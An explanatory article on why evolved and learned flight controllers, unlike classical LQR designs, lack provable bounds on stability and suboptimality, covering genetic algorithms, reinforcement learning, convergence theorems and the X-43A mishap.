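# Learned and evolved flight controllers: why their performance is hard to bound, and how aviation validates them

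## What does a flight controller do, and what can be proved about a classical one?

A flight controller is the rule, usually software, that turns sensor readings and commands into movements of an aircraft's control surfaces, rotors or engines. Every autopilot contains one, and so does every fly-by-wire aircraft, in which a computer sits between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. Engineers normally derive the rule from equations that describe how the aircraft moves. Other controllers come from a program that either varies candidates and keeps the ones that score best in tests (an evolved controller) or adjusts the parameters of a neural network using data or simulated flights (a learned controller). Both kinds can fly well, but their designers usually cannot prove how close a controller comes to the best possible one, how large its errors can grow, or that it is stable everywhere.

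For classical controllers engineers can prove some of these things, though under narrower conditions than people tend to remember.

### The closed loop

One kind of flight controller is an autopilot that holds pitch, the angle of the aircraft's nose above or below the horizon. The pilot or a navigation computer supplies a command, such as 11 degrees nose up. Sensors measure the pitch angle and how fast it is changing. The controller compares these measurements with the command and moves the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail that pushes the nose up or down. The aircraft's response changes the next measurements, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The aircraft and controller form a closed loop because each acts on the other. Stability is a property of the whole loop, so a controller that works on one airframe can fail on another.

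The state of the aircraft is the list of numbers needed, along with the elevator's future movements, to calculate its future motion. *Example*, a teaching page from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Michigan that uses data from a Boeing airliner, describes the state with three numbers: the pitch angle, the pitch rate, and the angle of attack, which is the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the oncoming air. A disturbance is anything outside the loop that changes the state, such as the wind gusts in MathWorks' *Aircraft Longitudinal Flight Control*, a sample model for engineers. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes, loads and attitudes in which the aircraft is approved to fly.

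In the teaching page's example, deflecting the elevator and holding it there gives an unstable response, so the aircraft needs a controller. The page requires that, after a command of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), the pitch angle reach 0.2 radians within 2 seconds, never exceed 0.22, and settle between 0.196 and 0.204 within 10 seconds. To simplify the equations, CMU and UM assume that changing pitch never changes the aircraft's speed, which they call unrealistic.

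### Stability, safety, performance

Stability means that the aircraft returns to its intended condition after a disturbance. Safety, to control engineers, means that the aircraft never enters a forbidden state, such as an angle of attack at which the wing stalls and loses lift. Performance means a bound on some measure of quality, such as the error ("never more than one degree off") or the suboptimality gap. To measure this gap, engineers choose a cost that adds up tracking error, control effort and other penalties over a flight. The gap is the difference between the controller's cost and the lowest cost any controller could achieve.

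A good controller has all of these properties, so they are easy to confuse, but a controller can have one without another. Suppose the wing stalls at 15 degrees, and a gust raises the angle of attack from 3 degrees to 10. If the equations show the angle rising past 17 before it settles back at 3, the loop is stable in the equations, but the aircraft has stalled. Conversely, if the nose keeps pitching up and down by two degrees and never settles, the loop is not stable in the sense above, yet the aircraft may stay far from every forbidden state.

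### One case worked in full

The simplest unstable plant ("plant" is the engineers' word for the thing under control) is

dx/dt = x + u

where x is the deviation from the intended condition and u is the control. With u = 0 the deviation doubles every 0.69 seconds, taking time in seconds. (Real aircraft can be unstable too. The Wright Flyer was, and its pilot had to correct it continuously.) Let the cost be the integral of x² + u² over all future time, so that large deviations and large control movements both count against the controller.

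Now try a rule proportional to the deviation, u = −kx. The loop becomes dx/dt = −(k − 1)x, so the deviation dies away for any gain k above 1, and the integral comes out as

cost = (1 + k²) / (2(k − 1)) × x₀²

where x₀ is the deviation at the start. The minimum lies at k = 1 + √2, or about 2.414, and the cost there happens to be 2.414 x₀² as well.

| Gain k | Cost, in units of x₀² | Excess over the optimum |
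|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11.05 | 358% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 3.6% |
| 2.414 | 2.414 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 17% |
| 10 | 5.61 | 132% |

All five gains give a stable loop, but the first has a cost more than four times the optimum. A proof of stability alone therefore doesn't establish how well a controller performs.

So far 2.414 is only the best among rules of the form −kx. Could some cleverer rule do better, perhaps a nonlinear one, or one with memory? It could not, and the proof is short. Write P for 2.414, which satisfies P² = 2P + 1. If the controller brings x to zero, the quantity Px² starts at Px₀² and ends at nothing, and along the way it changes at the rate 2Px(x + u). Adding that rate inside the integral and collecting terms gives

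cost = Px₀² + ∫ (u + Px)² dt

The last term is the integral of a square, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only if u = −Px at all times. Hespanha completes the square in the same way for any number of states and controls.

The formula gives the optimum, and its integral is exactly the suboptimality gap for any controller that brings x to zero. With k = 4, the gap is 0.419 x₀², which is the 17% in the table. Calculating the gap analytically in this way depends on having a known linear equation for the plant and a quadratic cost.

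Optimality also depends on the choice of cost. If a steady gust adds a push of size w to the plant, the deviation settles at w/(k − 1), which is 0.71w for the "optimal" gain and 0.33w for k = 4. The k = 4 controller, which was 17% worse under the original cost, therefore leaves less than half the deviation. If the cost penalises only u² and not x², the optimal controller does nothing, which has zero cost but lets the deviation grow without limit.

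Engineers call the general version the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. The plant is dx/dt = Ax + Bu, with x and u now lists of numbers and A and B matrices. The cost is the integral of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the designer chooses the weights Q and R. The best rule is u = −R⁻¹BᵀPx, and the matrix P solves the algebraic Riccati equation,

AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0

which for the scalar plant reduces to the P² = 2P + 1 above. A computer solves it routinely. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, list among the reasons for the popularity of this family of methods that it gives an "absolute scale of merit", meaning that a designer learns the limit of performance and can measure any other design against it. They also note its use in aircraft design and the space programme.

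### Lyapunov functions

The scalar case was easy because one can solve the equation and see that x dies away, but engineers usually can't solve the full, nonlinear equations of an aircraft. In the 1890s, the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove stability without solving the equations. Friction drains energy from a swinging pendulum, so we know it must end up hanging at rest without calculating its path. A Lyapunov function V generalises this energy. It is zero at the intended condition, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. If an engineer can find such a function, the loop is stable in the region where those conditions hold.

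For dx/dt = x + u with u = −kx, V = x² is a Lyapunov function when k > 1, because its rate of change, −2(k − 1)x², is then negative everywhere except at x = 0. In an LQR loop, the optimal remaining cost, xᵀPx, is a Lyapunov function under mild conditions on the weights, so computing the optimal controller also proves it stable. There is no general method for finding a V for nonlinear loops, and failing to find one does not show whether the loop is stable.

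The linear proof is correct for a plant without stops, but real elevators have them. Suppose u is limited to between −1 and 1 and the controller keeps the optimal gain. At a deviation of 0.9, the controller commands a value beyond the limit, so u stays at −1. The deviation still shrinks, because its rate of change, 0.9 − 1, is negative. At a deviation of 1.1 it grows, and no controller could prevent that. The same V = x² therefore proves stability only for deviations smaller than 1.

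A Lyapunov function V can sometimes prove safety as well. Since V only decreases, the state can never leave the region where V is at most a constant c, if the conditions hold throughout that region. If the region contains no forbidden state, an aircraft that starts there stays safe.

### Stability margins, and how they vanish

A stability margin measures how much the loop can change before the aircraft becomes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can change, for example because an elevator is more effective than the designer expected. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees of a sine wave's cycle. Wong and Athans (1975) explain that a classical design with reasonable margins stays stable through reasonable changes in the plant and through effects like saturation, although its performance degrades somewhat.

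LQR has stability margins that hold for every plant and every choice of weights, provided the control penalties are separate from the state penalties. The loop stays stable if the gain is multiplied by any factor above one half, and the phase margin is at least 60 degrees. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, trace the result to an inequality of Rudolf Kalman's. For a single control, let L be the complex number that describes how a sine wave of a given frequency changes in size and phase on one trip round the loop. The loop is on the edge of instability when L = −1 at some frequency. Kalman's inequality keeps L at a distance of at least 1 from −1 at every frequency. So where L is real and negative, it is −2 or less, and the gain would have to be cut at least in half to bring it to −1. Where L has size 1, its phase would have to shift by at least 60 degrees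 to bring it to −1.

Wong and Athans extended the gain result to several controls changing at once. They were thinking of future aircraft, which they expected to be less naturally stable and structurally more flexible, and so to need automatic control of several actuators together.

But LQR needs the whole state, and aircraft can rarely measure all of it, or measure it without noise. The standard remedy is to estimate the state with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines noisy measurements with a model of the plant, and apply the LQR rule to the estimate. This combination is called LQG, for linear quadratic Gaussian. Like LQR, it is stable and optimal on the model, provided the noise is of the assumed kind. But it has no guaranteed stability margins, as Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*.

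His proof is a counterexample with two states, one control and one measurement. Let q be the weight on the state in the cost and σ the intensity of the random disturbance, and let f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Let m be the ratio of the control's true gain to its value in the filter's model. The loop is unstable if m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 1, a gain 5.6% higher than modeled makes the loop unstable. An elevator's force grows with the square of airspeed, so flying less than 3% faster than the model assumes would produce an error that large. With q = σ = 10,000, the tolerable error is about 0.01%, and it approaches zero as q and σ grow.

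Many LQG designs still have healthy margins, but the counterexample shows that LQG does not guarantee them. Doyle concluded that designers must check the margins of each design, as their classical predecessors did. He added that the problem is not confined to unstable plants. To improve robustness, he suggested designing the filter as though extra noise entered the system, which deliberately makes it worse than optimal. The need for this trade-off shows that a controller can have a suboptimality gap of zero and almost no stability margin.

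### The model and the aircraft

These proofs all apply to equations that model the aircraft, not to the aircraft itself. Margins help, but they are also calculated from the model and protect only against the kinds of error they measure. In the scalar example, which has no delay, the optimal loop has an infinite gain margin, meaning it stays stable however much the gain increases. With a delay of a tenth of a second between measurement and control, which any real computer and actuator might introduce, the loop becomes unstable at a gain of about 15, roughly six times the optimal value.

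NASA lost a vehicle to this kind of error on 2 June 2001. The X-43A was a small hypersonic research craft that rode on the nose of a modified Pegasus rocket, which was dropped from a B-52 bomber. About 11.5 seconds after release, the combined vehicle began to roll from side to side two and a half times a second, with each swing larger than the last. By 13 seconds, the rudder actuator had stalled. Half a second later, a control surface on the right side failed under the load, and range controllers ended the flight at 48.6 seconds.

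The project had required a gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of 2, and its analysts predicted 8 decibels, a factor of 2.5, for the roll axis. According to the X-43A Mishap Investigation Board's *Report of Findings X-43A Mishap* (2003), the root cause was a control system designed with inaccurate models that "overestimated the system margins". The Pegasus models came from flights on a gentler path. Near the speed of sound, the X-43A's booster met a dynamic pressure (the pressure of the oncoming air) of 650 pounds per square foot, compared with about 300 on a typical Pegasus launch. Engineers had also underestimated how far the fin mechanism would give under load, entered wind tunnel data incorrectly, and left out the changes that heat protection made to the vehicle's outer shape.

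When the X-43A Mishap Investigation Board corrected these errors, the predicted margin fell from 8 decibels to less than 2, but the model was still stable. The investigators could reproduce the loss only when they applied all the corrections together and also varied the uncertain parameters.

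## How are flight controllers evolved or trained?

Around the time NASA lost the X-43A, two engineers at the University of Queensland were designing a controller for another hypersonic vehicle, which existed only in simulation. It was 8.25 metres long and had a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air flowing through it faster than sound. *Evolutionary Design of Robust Flight Control for a Hypersonic Aircraft*, a doctoral thesis (Austin, 2002), found that the vehicle was so unstable that with no controller and a little turbulence it was lost in under half a second.

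The simulator recalculated the shock waves, combustion and thrust at every time step. To use LQR on such a vehicle, an engineer must first approximate the simulator with linear equations, usually a different set for each flight condition. Austin and Jacobs (2003), in *Can trained monkeys design flight controllers for hypersonic vehicles?*, skipped that step by using a genetic algorithm, the best-known kind of evolutionary algorithm. A genetic algorithm needs only a score for each controller tested in the simulator.

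### Evolving 27 numbers

An evolutionary algorithm works on lists of numbers, so the engineer first has to encode a controller as a list. Austin and Jacobs built theirs from fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true. The controller takes the angle-of-attack error, the pitch rate and the elevator angle as inputs, and outputs how fast the elevator should move. Each input has three overlapping categories (negative, zero and positive), so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, with one rule for each. For example, one rule might be "if the error is positive, the pitch rate is zero and the elevator angle is zero, move the elevator at rate y."

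Suppose the error, on a scale from −1 to 1, is 0.4, and the other two inputs are exactly zero. The error counts as 60% "zero" and 40% "positive", so two rules apply, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. If their outputs are 0 and −0.5, the command is −0.2 times a fixed scale factor. The engineers chose the categories and conditions in advance, so candidate controllers differ only in their 27 outputs, and each can be written as a list of 27 numbers.

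The algorithm began with 30 random lists. It tested each one in flights of up to two seconds from 42 starting conditions, spread around six points on the planned trajectory. The score, or fitness, combined five measurements: how long the flight lasted before the vehicle was lost, the average and accumulated angle-of-attack error, and the largest error and pitch rate in the final second. Fitness is an inverted penalty, so higher is better.

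Nearly all random controllers crash the vehicle, and how smoothly they fly before crashing hardly matters. Austin therefore made flight time dominate the score at first. The weights on the other measurements grew with the square of the generation number and reached their full values halfway through the run. After that, the tolerance on angle of attack tightened from 3 degrees to half a degree.

To select parents, the algorithm gave candidates with above-average fitness extra copies in a mating pool, then drew from the pool at random. In 60% of cases it applied crossover, which blends two parents. If one parent has 0.8 for a given rule and the other has −0.2, a random mixing factor of 0.3 gives one child 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × (−0.2) = 0.1 and the other child 0.5. Each number in a child then had a 20% chance of mutation, a random change whose maximum size shrank during the run. The children replaced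 the whole population, and the cycle repeated for 500 generations.

That makes 30 × 500 × 42 = 630,000 simulated flights, or up to 350 hours of simulated flight time. Austin put the computing time for such a design at about a day on one processor. The best final controller followed random changes in the commanded angle of attack while the experimenters moved the vehicle along its trajectory. Austin and Jacobs note that, because the same set of rules is used everywhere, the search gives up some stability at each point of the trajectory to get stability along all of it.

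### Getting what the score asks for

The search maximises the score as written, which may differ from what the engineer meant. Austin and Jacobs warn that the search can expose "undesirable features" that nobody noticed when specifying the objective. They list five possible causes of a failed design, all of which they had experienced: the algorithm's settings, its structure, the vehicle model, starting conditions from which no controller could recover, and a wrong objective.

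In the thesis, for example, Austin needed a guidance law to hold the vehicle on its planned path, as well as a controller to keep it stable. When the score was simply the altitude error added up over the flight, the search soon produced guidance laws that scored better by making the stabilising controller fail, because a flight that ends early has less time to accumulate error. In another experiment, a different search method fine-tuned a fuzzy controller and produced large overshoots because the score did not penalise them. Plots of the flights reveal both faults, but neither the plots nor the score can reveal a fault that appears only in conditions outside the test set.

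Evolution can also set the form of the equations. In *Stochastic Design of a Non-Linear Controller for Autonomous UAV Recovery*, Khantsis and Bourmistrova evolved a controller to land a 35-kilogram drone on a frigate by hooking a wire above the deck. The control laws started as constants and gained terms through mutation. Controllers first had to stay in the air in calm weather, then fly towards the target, then meet the full landing requirements, and finally do all this with turbulence, sensor noise and a moving ship. The researchers recommend allowing at least 100,000 simulations. Even with identical settings, some evolutionary runs took more than twice as long as others to converge.

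The resulting formulas are hard to read. One elevator law from partway through the process multiplies an angle, a rate of rotation, the airspeed and an acceleration inside several layers of brackets. Khantsis and Bourmistrova call such laws incomprehensible, say that tuning them by hand is usually worthless, and conclude that extensive testing is the only way to verify them.

### Reinforcement learning

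A genetic algorithm uses only the total score of each candidate. Reinforcement learning also uses what happened at each step of a flight. The controller is called a policy, and it is usually a neural network: layers of simple units, each of which adds up its inputs with adjustable weights and passes the sum through a fixed curve. At every step of a simulated flight, or episode, the policy turns observations into commands and the simulator returns a reward, a number that says how good that step was. The aim is a high return, the sum of future rewards

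r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) trained policies to keep a small drone on a path after an aileron or the rudder had stuck. Their simplest policy has two layers of 64 units and runs 25 times a second. Each time, it takes in 40 numbers, including position errors, rotation rates, its own previous commands and a description of the fault, and outputs commands for the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle.

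Most of the reward is for staying on the path. Along each of three axes, a position error of e metres earns 0.5 × exp(−0.37e) per step, which is 0.5 for no error, 0.35 for one metre and 0.01 for ten. Smaller terms reward the right attitude and rotation rates, and penalties discourage abrupt commands and commands near the actuators' limits. The wind, gusts, sensor noise and aerodynamics varied randomly across episodes. In some episodes, a control surface was stuck from the start, and in others it stuck partway through.

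During training, the policy's commands include some random variation so the algorithm can compare alternatives. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from each situation. If a command leads to a higher return than the critic predicted, the algorithm shifts the policy's weights to make that command more likely in similar situations. If the return is lower, it makes the command less likely. The algorithm uses calculus to find the direction in which to shift all the weights at once. Marquis and Farhood used proximal policy optimisation, which also limits how much one update can change the policy.

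After training, the drone runs only the policy, with its weights frozen and without the critic or the random variation. For the 40-input network, the policy has 7,044 of the 13,897 parameters involved in training.

Marquis and Farhood then tested each policy in 1,000 episodes per set. With control surfaces stuck much as in training, the simple network kept the drone stable, with a worst path error of 37 metres. When the rudder jumped between positions for up to ten seconds, a fault not included in training, its worst error rose to 160 metres. Two other designs, in which a small extra network adjusts the policy's internal parameters to suit the fault, stayed under 30 metres in the same test.

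That is a strong result for the new designs, but one of them is sensitive to its rank, a number the engineer chooses that sets how flexibly the extra network can adjust the policy. With the jumping rudder, ranks of 32 and 64 gave average peak errors of 22 and 20 metres, but a rank of 48 gave more than 150 metres. An engineer who had tried only 32 and 64 would have had no reason to expect such a large error at 48.

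### Frozen or adapting

All the controllers above are fixed before flight. Even the ones that adjust to a fault always produce the same command for the same fault and observations. Other controllers keep changing their parameters in the air. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) applies this approach to a drone's attitude. An adapting controller may cope with damage that nobody simulated, but after a few minutes in the air, its parameters are no longer the ones engineers tested on the ground. Khantsis and Bourmistrova saw no need for adaptation, since their drone's final approach lasts only 8 to 20 seconds.

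### Combining evolution and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually needs fewer simulated flights than evolution, but its progress can be erratic, and a policy may suddenly lose abilities. Gavra and van Kampen (2024), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two methods to control the attitude of a damaged aircraft. Their simulator, which other engineers had validated against flight data, models a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. The policy takes seven numbers as input and moves the elevator, ailerons and rudder to follow commands of up to 25 degrees in pitch and 45 degrees in roll.

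The algorithm keeps a population of 10 or 50 neural networks and trains one more with a reinforcement learning method called TD3. All of them fly, and their experience goes into a shared memory that the TD3 network learns from. Once per generation, a copy of that network replaces the weakest member of the population.

Gavra and van Kampen adapted crossover and mutation to neural networks. Blending the weights of two good networks often gives a bad one, so their crossover trains the child to imitate, in each situation, whichever parent's command the critic rates higher. Mutation adds random noise to the weights, but less to those that strongly affect the commands near a stall or in a steep bank. This makes dangerous offspring less likely, but Gavra and van Kampen say the offspring have no safety guarantee.

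Their score also closes the loophole that Austin's search had found. Every step of a flight earns either zero or a negative reward, so a controller could otherwise score better by crashing early. They therefore set the penalty for a crash at twenty times the worst tracking penalty possible in the time remaining.

Training used a single flight condition, an altitude of 2,000 metres and a speed of 90 metres per second, with no faults. The tests covered that condition, six faults (among them iced wings, a shifted centre of gravity and a jammed rudder) and three other changes, such as a higher speed. The hybrid method tracked commands better than TD3 alone in nine of the ten cases. With the ailerons limited to 1 degree of movement, the best network in the hybrid's population of 50 had a 45% lower error than TD3 alone. With the elevator at 30% of its normal effectiveness, the hybrid's advantage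 was 6.4%, which was not statistically significant. With the rudder jammed at 15 degrees, TD3 alone did better by 6.1%.

The population of 50 had five times as much simulated experience as TD3, so evolution may not account for all of its advantage. A clearer difference was that TD3 moved the control surfaces in rapid, jittery bursts, while the population of 50 moved them smoothly. Gavra and van Kampen suggest, as one cause, that the simulated aircraft damped out the jitter before it could affect the tracking error, so the score hardly penalised it. On a real aircraft, the actuators would have to follow those jittery commands, with friction and imperfections that the simulator left out.

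### ALPHA

The best-known evolved controller is probably ALPHA, a program that flies groups of fighters in simulated air combat. It also chooses tactics and fires missiles, so its task is much broader than holding an angle of attack.

ALPHA has more than 150 inputs. A single set of fuzzy rules like Austin's, with three categories per input, would need at least 3¹⁵⁰ rules, a number with 72 digits. ALPHA avoids this by using a genetic fuzzy tree, a method that *Genetic Fuzzy Trees and their Application Towards Autonomous Training and Control* (Ernest, Cohen and Kivelevitch, 2015) introduced for simulated ground-attack missions. The tree splits the problem into many small fuzzy systems, some of which feed their outputs to others, and all of them are evolved together. In ALPHA, for example, one small system estimates the effective range of a threat from distance and altitude. Another combines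 that range with the threat's direction and turning rate to give a "defensiveness" between 0 and 100%. The drawback is that the designer may leave out an important connection when splitting the problem.

*Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes how ALPHA was trained. Candidates first fought an existing US Air Force Research Laboratory controller and then frozen versions of ALPHA. The team scored them on kills, misses and losses, and subtracted points for how defensive each aircraft was throughout the fight, because the counts alone would have scored a comfortable win and a lucky one the same. The training ran on a cheap desktop computer.

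In the main test mission, ALPHA had four fighters against two that had longer-range missiles and support from a radar aircraft. Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel and fighter instructor, easily beat the older controller. Against ALPHA, over repeated attempts, he never scored a kill and was shot down every time. ALPHA's numerical advantage makes this result hard to interpret. Lee had also helped develop ALPHA's tactics and co-authored the paper, so he was not an independent tester. Ernest and Cohen called the results preliminary and left formal ones to later publications.

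### What the designer has at the end

These methods appeal to engineers because they work where LQR is hard to apply. For instance, the dynamics of a spinning aircraft are far from linear. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) pairs a learned policy with a classical method for uncertain systems, tests the combination from 1,000 random starting conditions, and includes spin recovery among its experiments. Damage changes the aircraft's equations in flight, and training can include any kind of damage the simulator can represent. The score can combine any goals a program can compute, such as landing accuracy and smooth flying, whereas LQR needs a quadratic cost function. The simulator can be someone else's unmodified software, though it still has to resemble the aircraft.

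With LQR, the engineer also gets the controller's exact cost on the model and usually a proof of stability. Evolution and reinforcement learning, as described here, produce a list of parameters and scores on the cases tried. Austin and Jacobs got 27 parameters and scores from 42 starting conditions. Marquis and Farhood's simplest policy has 7,044 parameters, and its scores include the 160-metre error, the largest in the episodes they flew. These scores don't establish how badly a controller could perform in the next episode, or the lowest cost that another controller could have achieved.

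## Why is it unknown how far such a controller is from the best possible one?

Fleming and Purshouse, in *Genetic algorithms in control systems engineering*, recommend genetic algorithms to control engineers for problems that are hard to analyze mathematically. They are much more cautious about safety-critical systems. They write that every search is partly random and that nothing guarantees a result good enough to use on a running system. Some theory supports the algorithms, but they consider it "unlikely to prove sufficient to win the approval of standards agencies". Theorists have added to that theory since, but the judgment still holds for evolutionary algorithms. Reinforcement learning has stronger theorems, though they cover problems much simpler than flying an aircraft.

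### Convergence with no deadline

Rudolph proved in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* that the standard genetic algorithm never settles on the optimum. In his model, each candidate is a string of bits, and every bit has a fixed probability of flipping in each generation. The algorithm can therefore get from any population to any other, with a probability that may be tiny but is never zero. Over an endless run, it finds the best string infinitely often but loses it each time, because mutation can always destroy every copy.

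Storing the best string found so far solves this problem. The probability that the stored string is the optimum then approaches 1 as the run goes on. Rudolph attributes this convergence to the "trick" of storing the best string, not to the genetic algorithm itself. Drawing strings at random and keeping the best one would also reach the optimum eventually. Rudolph's *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* gives conditions under which the result extends beyond bit strings.

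A recent theorem of this kind appears in *Evolutionary Adaptive Neighborhood Learning* (2026), which uses a genetic algorithm to tune a method for classifying data. The probability that the best score still falls short after g generations is at most (1 − ε)^g, for some positive ε. The theorem proves that ε exists but doesn't give its value, so it doesn't establish a rate of progress. If ε were 10⁻¹², the bound after 500 generations would be 0.9999999995. The theorem also applies only if the user switches off the rule that ends a run when progress stalls.

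Practical algorithms often break the conditions in other ways. Austin and Jacobs shrank their mutations during the run, so late in the search no single mutation could make a large jump. Rudolph's proof doesn't cover this because it assumes a fixed mutation rate. Other algorithms adjust their own mutations as they run, which speeds up the search. Rudolph proved in *Self-Adaptation and Global Convergence* (1999) that the probability of these algorithms reaching the optimum is in general less than 1. *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) notes that being able to reach every possible candidate is a very strong requirement, and that evolutionary algorithms do not meet it in general.

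### No test for having arrived

An engineer can't tell from a controller's score of 0.83 whether 0.84 is possible. Engineers could accept a slow search if they had a way to tell when it had found the optimum.

Studniarski (2009), in *Stopping criteria for a general model of genetic algorithm*, calculated how many generations are enough to find an optimum with a chosen probability δ. For strings of ℓ bits, a mutation rate μ, a population of r and a single best string, the number is

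ln(1 − δ) / (r ln(1 − μ^ℓ))

rounded up. With 20 bits, a mutation rate of 1%, a population of 100 and a probability of 95%, that comes to about 3 × 10³⁸ generations. Yet there are only 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, so the engineer could simply test them all.

The formula gives a number of generations that always suffices, but a real run may need far fewer. The number is so large because the formula assumes that mutation must flip all 20 bits at once and, as Studniarski points out, takes no account of selection or crossover. Raising the mutation rate towards one half brings the number down to about 31,000 generations, or 3.1 million strings. At that rate, though, every child is a random string, so the formula gives its lowest number when the algorithm is only guessing at random.

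Engineers cannot test every candidate for a real controller. If each of Austin and Jacobs's 27 numbers could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁷ possible lists, and their run tested 15,000. Engineers instead stop after a set number of generations or when the score stops improving. Reynes and Sabatier (2012) write in *A New Stopping Criterion for Genetic Algorithms* that stopping rules with a sound theoretical basis are difficult to obtain, and remain an open problem when the candidates consist of real numbers. Their own rule ends the run when the best candidate has turned up more often, over several generations, than would be likely if the search had not converged. This can show that the search has converged, but the controller it found may still be poor.

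Fleming and Purshouse report that researchers commonly repeat a genetic algorithm 20 to 30 times on a test problem because its results depend partly on chance. Suppose 30 runs end with scores between 2.6 and 2.9, where lower is better. The engineer knows how consistent the search is, but the best possible score could be 2.5 or 1.0, because all the runs might get stuck near the same suboptimal solution. Every run also encodes the controller as a list of 27 numbers, and even the best such list may fall well short of the best controller, which might need a fourth category for pitch rate or an extra sensor.

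### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorem, which people sometimes cite as evidence that no general-purpose search is worth much. They showed that, for any finite set of candidates and scores, all search methods that never test a candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of scores to candidates. For example, suppose three candidate controllers each either pass or fail a test, which gives eight possible tables of results. If the first two candidates fail, two tables remain, and the third candidate passes in one and fails in the other. The same is true after any other pair of results, so no way of choosing the next candidate beats any other on average over all eight tables.

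A genetic algorithm may still do better than guessing on an aircraft. The average covers every possible table of scores, and in nearly all of them similar controllers have unrelated scores. On an aircraft, a slight change to one rule usually changes the flight only slightly, so the scores of controllers already tried can guide the search. Because the algorithm has no advantage on average, any guarantee about the quality of its result must rest on facts about the problem.

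### Where learning reaches the optimum

Linear equations and a quadratic cost are facts of that kind. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2019) used them in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* to prove that policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning, finds the LQR optimum. Policy gradient repeatedly shifts the policy's parameters in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. Here the policy is u = −Kx, and the parameters are the gains in the matrix K.

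Success is not obvious. With three or more states, two sets of gains can each give a stable loop while their average gives an unstable one, so there can be a region of infinite cost between two good controllers. But Fazel and colleagues proved that the cost C(K) has a property known as gradient domination:

C(K) − C(K\*) ≤ λ‖∇C(K)‖²

where K\* is the optimal set of gains, ∇C(K) is the slope of the cost at K, and λ is a constant that depends on the problem. Wherever the slope is zero, the gap must be zero as well, so the method cannot get stuck at a poor controller. The plant dx/dt = x + u shows the same pattern: among the gains that stabilise it, the cost has a single flat point, at k = 2.414. A small slope also proves that the gap is small, which is exactly the stopping test that evolutionary search lacks.

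The result holds even if the algorithm has only a simulator and no equations. In that case, it simulates slightly altered copies of the controller and estimates the slope from how well each one performs. The number of simulations grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

The proof assumes a linear plant, a quadratic cost, and a linear policy with access to the whole state. Training must start from gains that already stabilise the plant. The random starting states must also vary in every direction, because otherwise a slope of zero might mean only that training never exercised part of the controller. Engineers could already solve this problem with the Riccati equation, so the theorem doesn't give them a controller they lacked. It does offer some reassurance about the method, because one of the variants it covers is a forerunner of the proximal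 policy optimisation that Marquis and Farhood used.

Marquis and Farhood's drone has nonlinear aerodynamics, a reward that is not quadratic, and a neural network as its policy. The network alone is enough to break gradient domination. If a network has two layers of weights, no constant terms, and units that output zero when their input is zero, then setting all its weights to zero makes its output zero. Changing any one weight leaves the output at zero, because the weights in the other layer are still zero, so the slope of the cost is zero. On an aircraft that is stable without control, the cost at this point is finite but could be far above the optimum. A slope of zero therefore no longer proves that the policy is optimal, although training avoids this particular point by starting from random weights.

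*Policy gradient converges to the globally optimal policy for nearly linear-quadratic regulators* (Han, Razaviyayn and Xu, 2024) extends the theorem slightly beyond linear plants. The plant has an extra nonlinear term, which must be small and built from functions the designer knows, and the policy includes a term built from the same functions. Training starts from a solution based on the linear part of the plant. Han and colleagues proved that the optimum lies close to this start, and that the cost is bowl-shaped in a region containing both. They warn that the cost may have many other local minima, where a search from an arbitrary start can get trapped. An aircraft cruising in calm air may nearly meet these conditions, but one in a spin does not.

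### Bounds larger than the scale

There are also guarantees for nonlinear plants. They come from approximate dynamic programming, the theory behind the critic networks used in training. Suppose a critic predicts the best achievable return from every situation, with an error of at most e, and the controller always picks the command that looks best according to the critic. When the controller compares two commands, its estimate of each future can be off by γe, where γ is the discount factor. The command it picks can therefore be worse than the best one by 2γe. It may repeat the mistake at every step, so the total loss is at most

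2γe(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γe / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is 198 times e. If the algorithm builds up its predictions over many rounds, with an error of up to e in each, the errors accumulate and the standard bound becomes 2γe / (1 − γ)², or 19,800 times e.

The position terms in Marquis and Farhood's reward add up to at most 1.5 per step, so with γ = 0.99 the return from these terms can't exceed 150. If a critic predicted every such return to within 1 point, the theorem would guarantee only that the controller loses no more than 198 points, which is more than the maximum return. To limit the loss to 15 points, the critic would have to be accurate to within 0.076 points in every situation, or 0.0008 if its errors accumulate over training.

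The actual loss is probably far smaller, since a critic's errors are unlikely to do as much harm as possible at every step. But e is the largest error over all situations, including those that never came up in training, and tests can measure the error only in the situations they sample.

### Bounding the gap afterwards

The guarantees described so far depend on how the search or training works. But a designer can also judge a finished controller without knowing whether it came from evolution, a neural network or a guess. Suppose the designer wants to minimize some objective and can prove that no controller could bring it below 2.0. A controller that achieves 2.6 is then at most 30% above the optimum.

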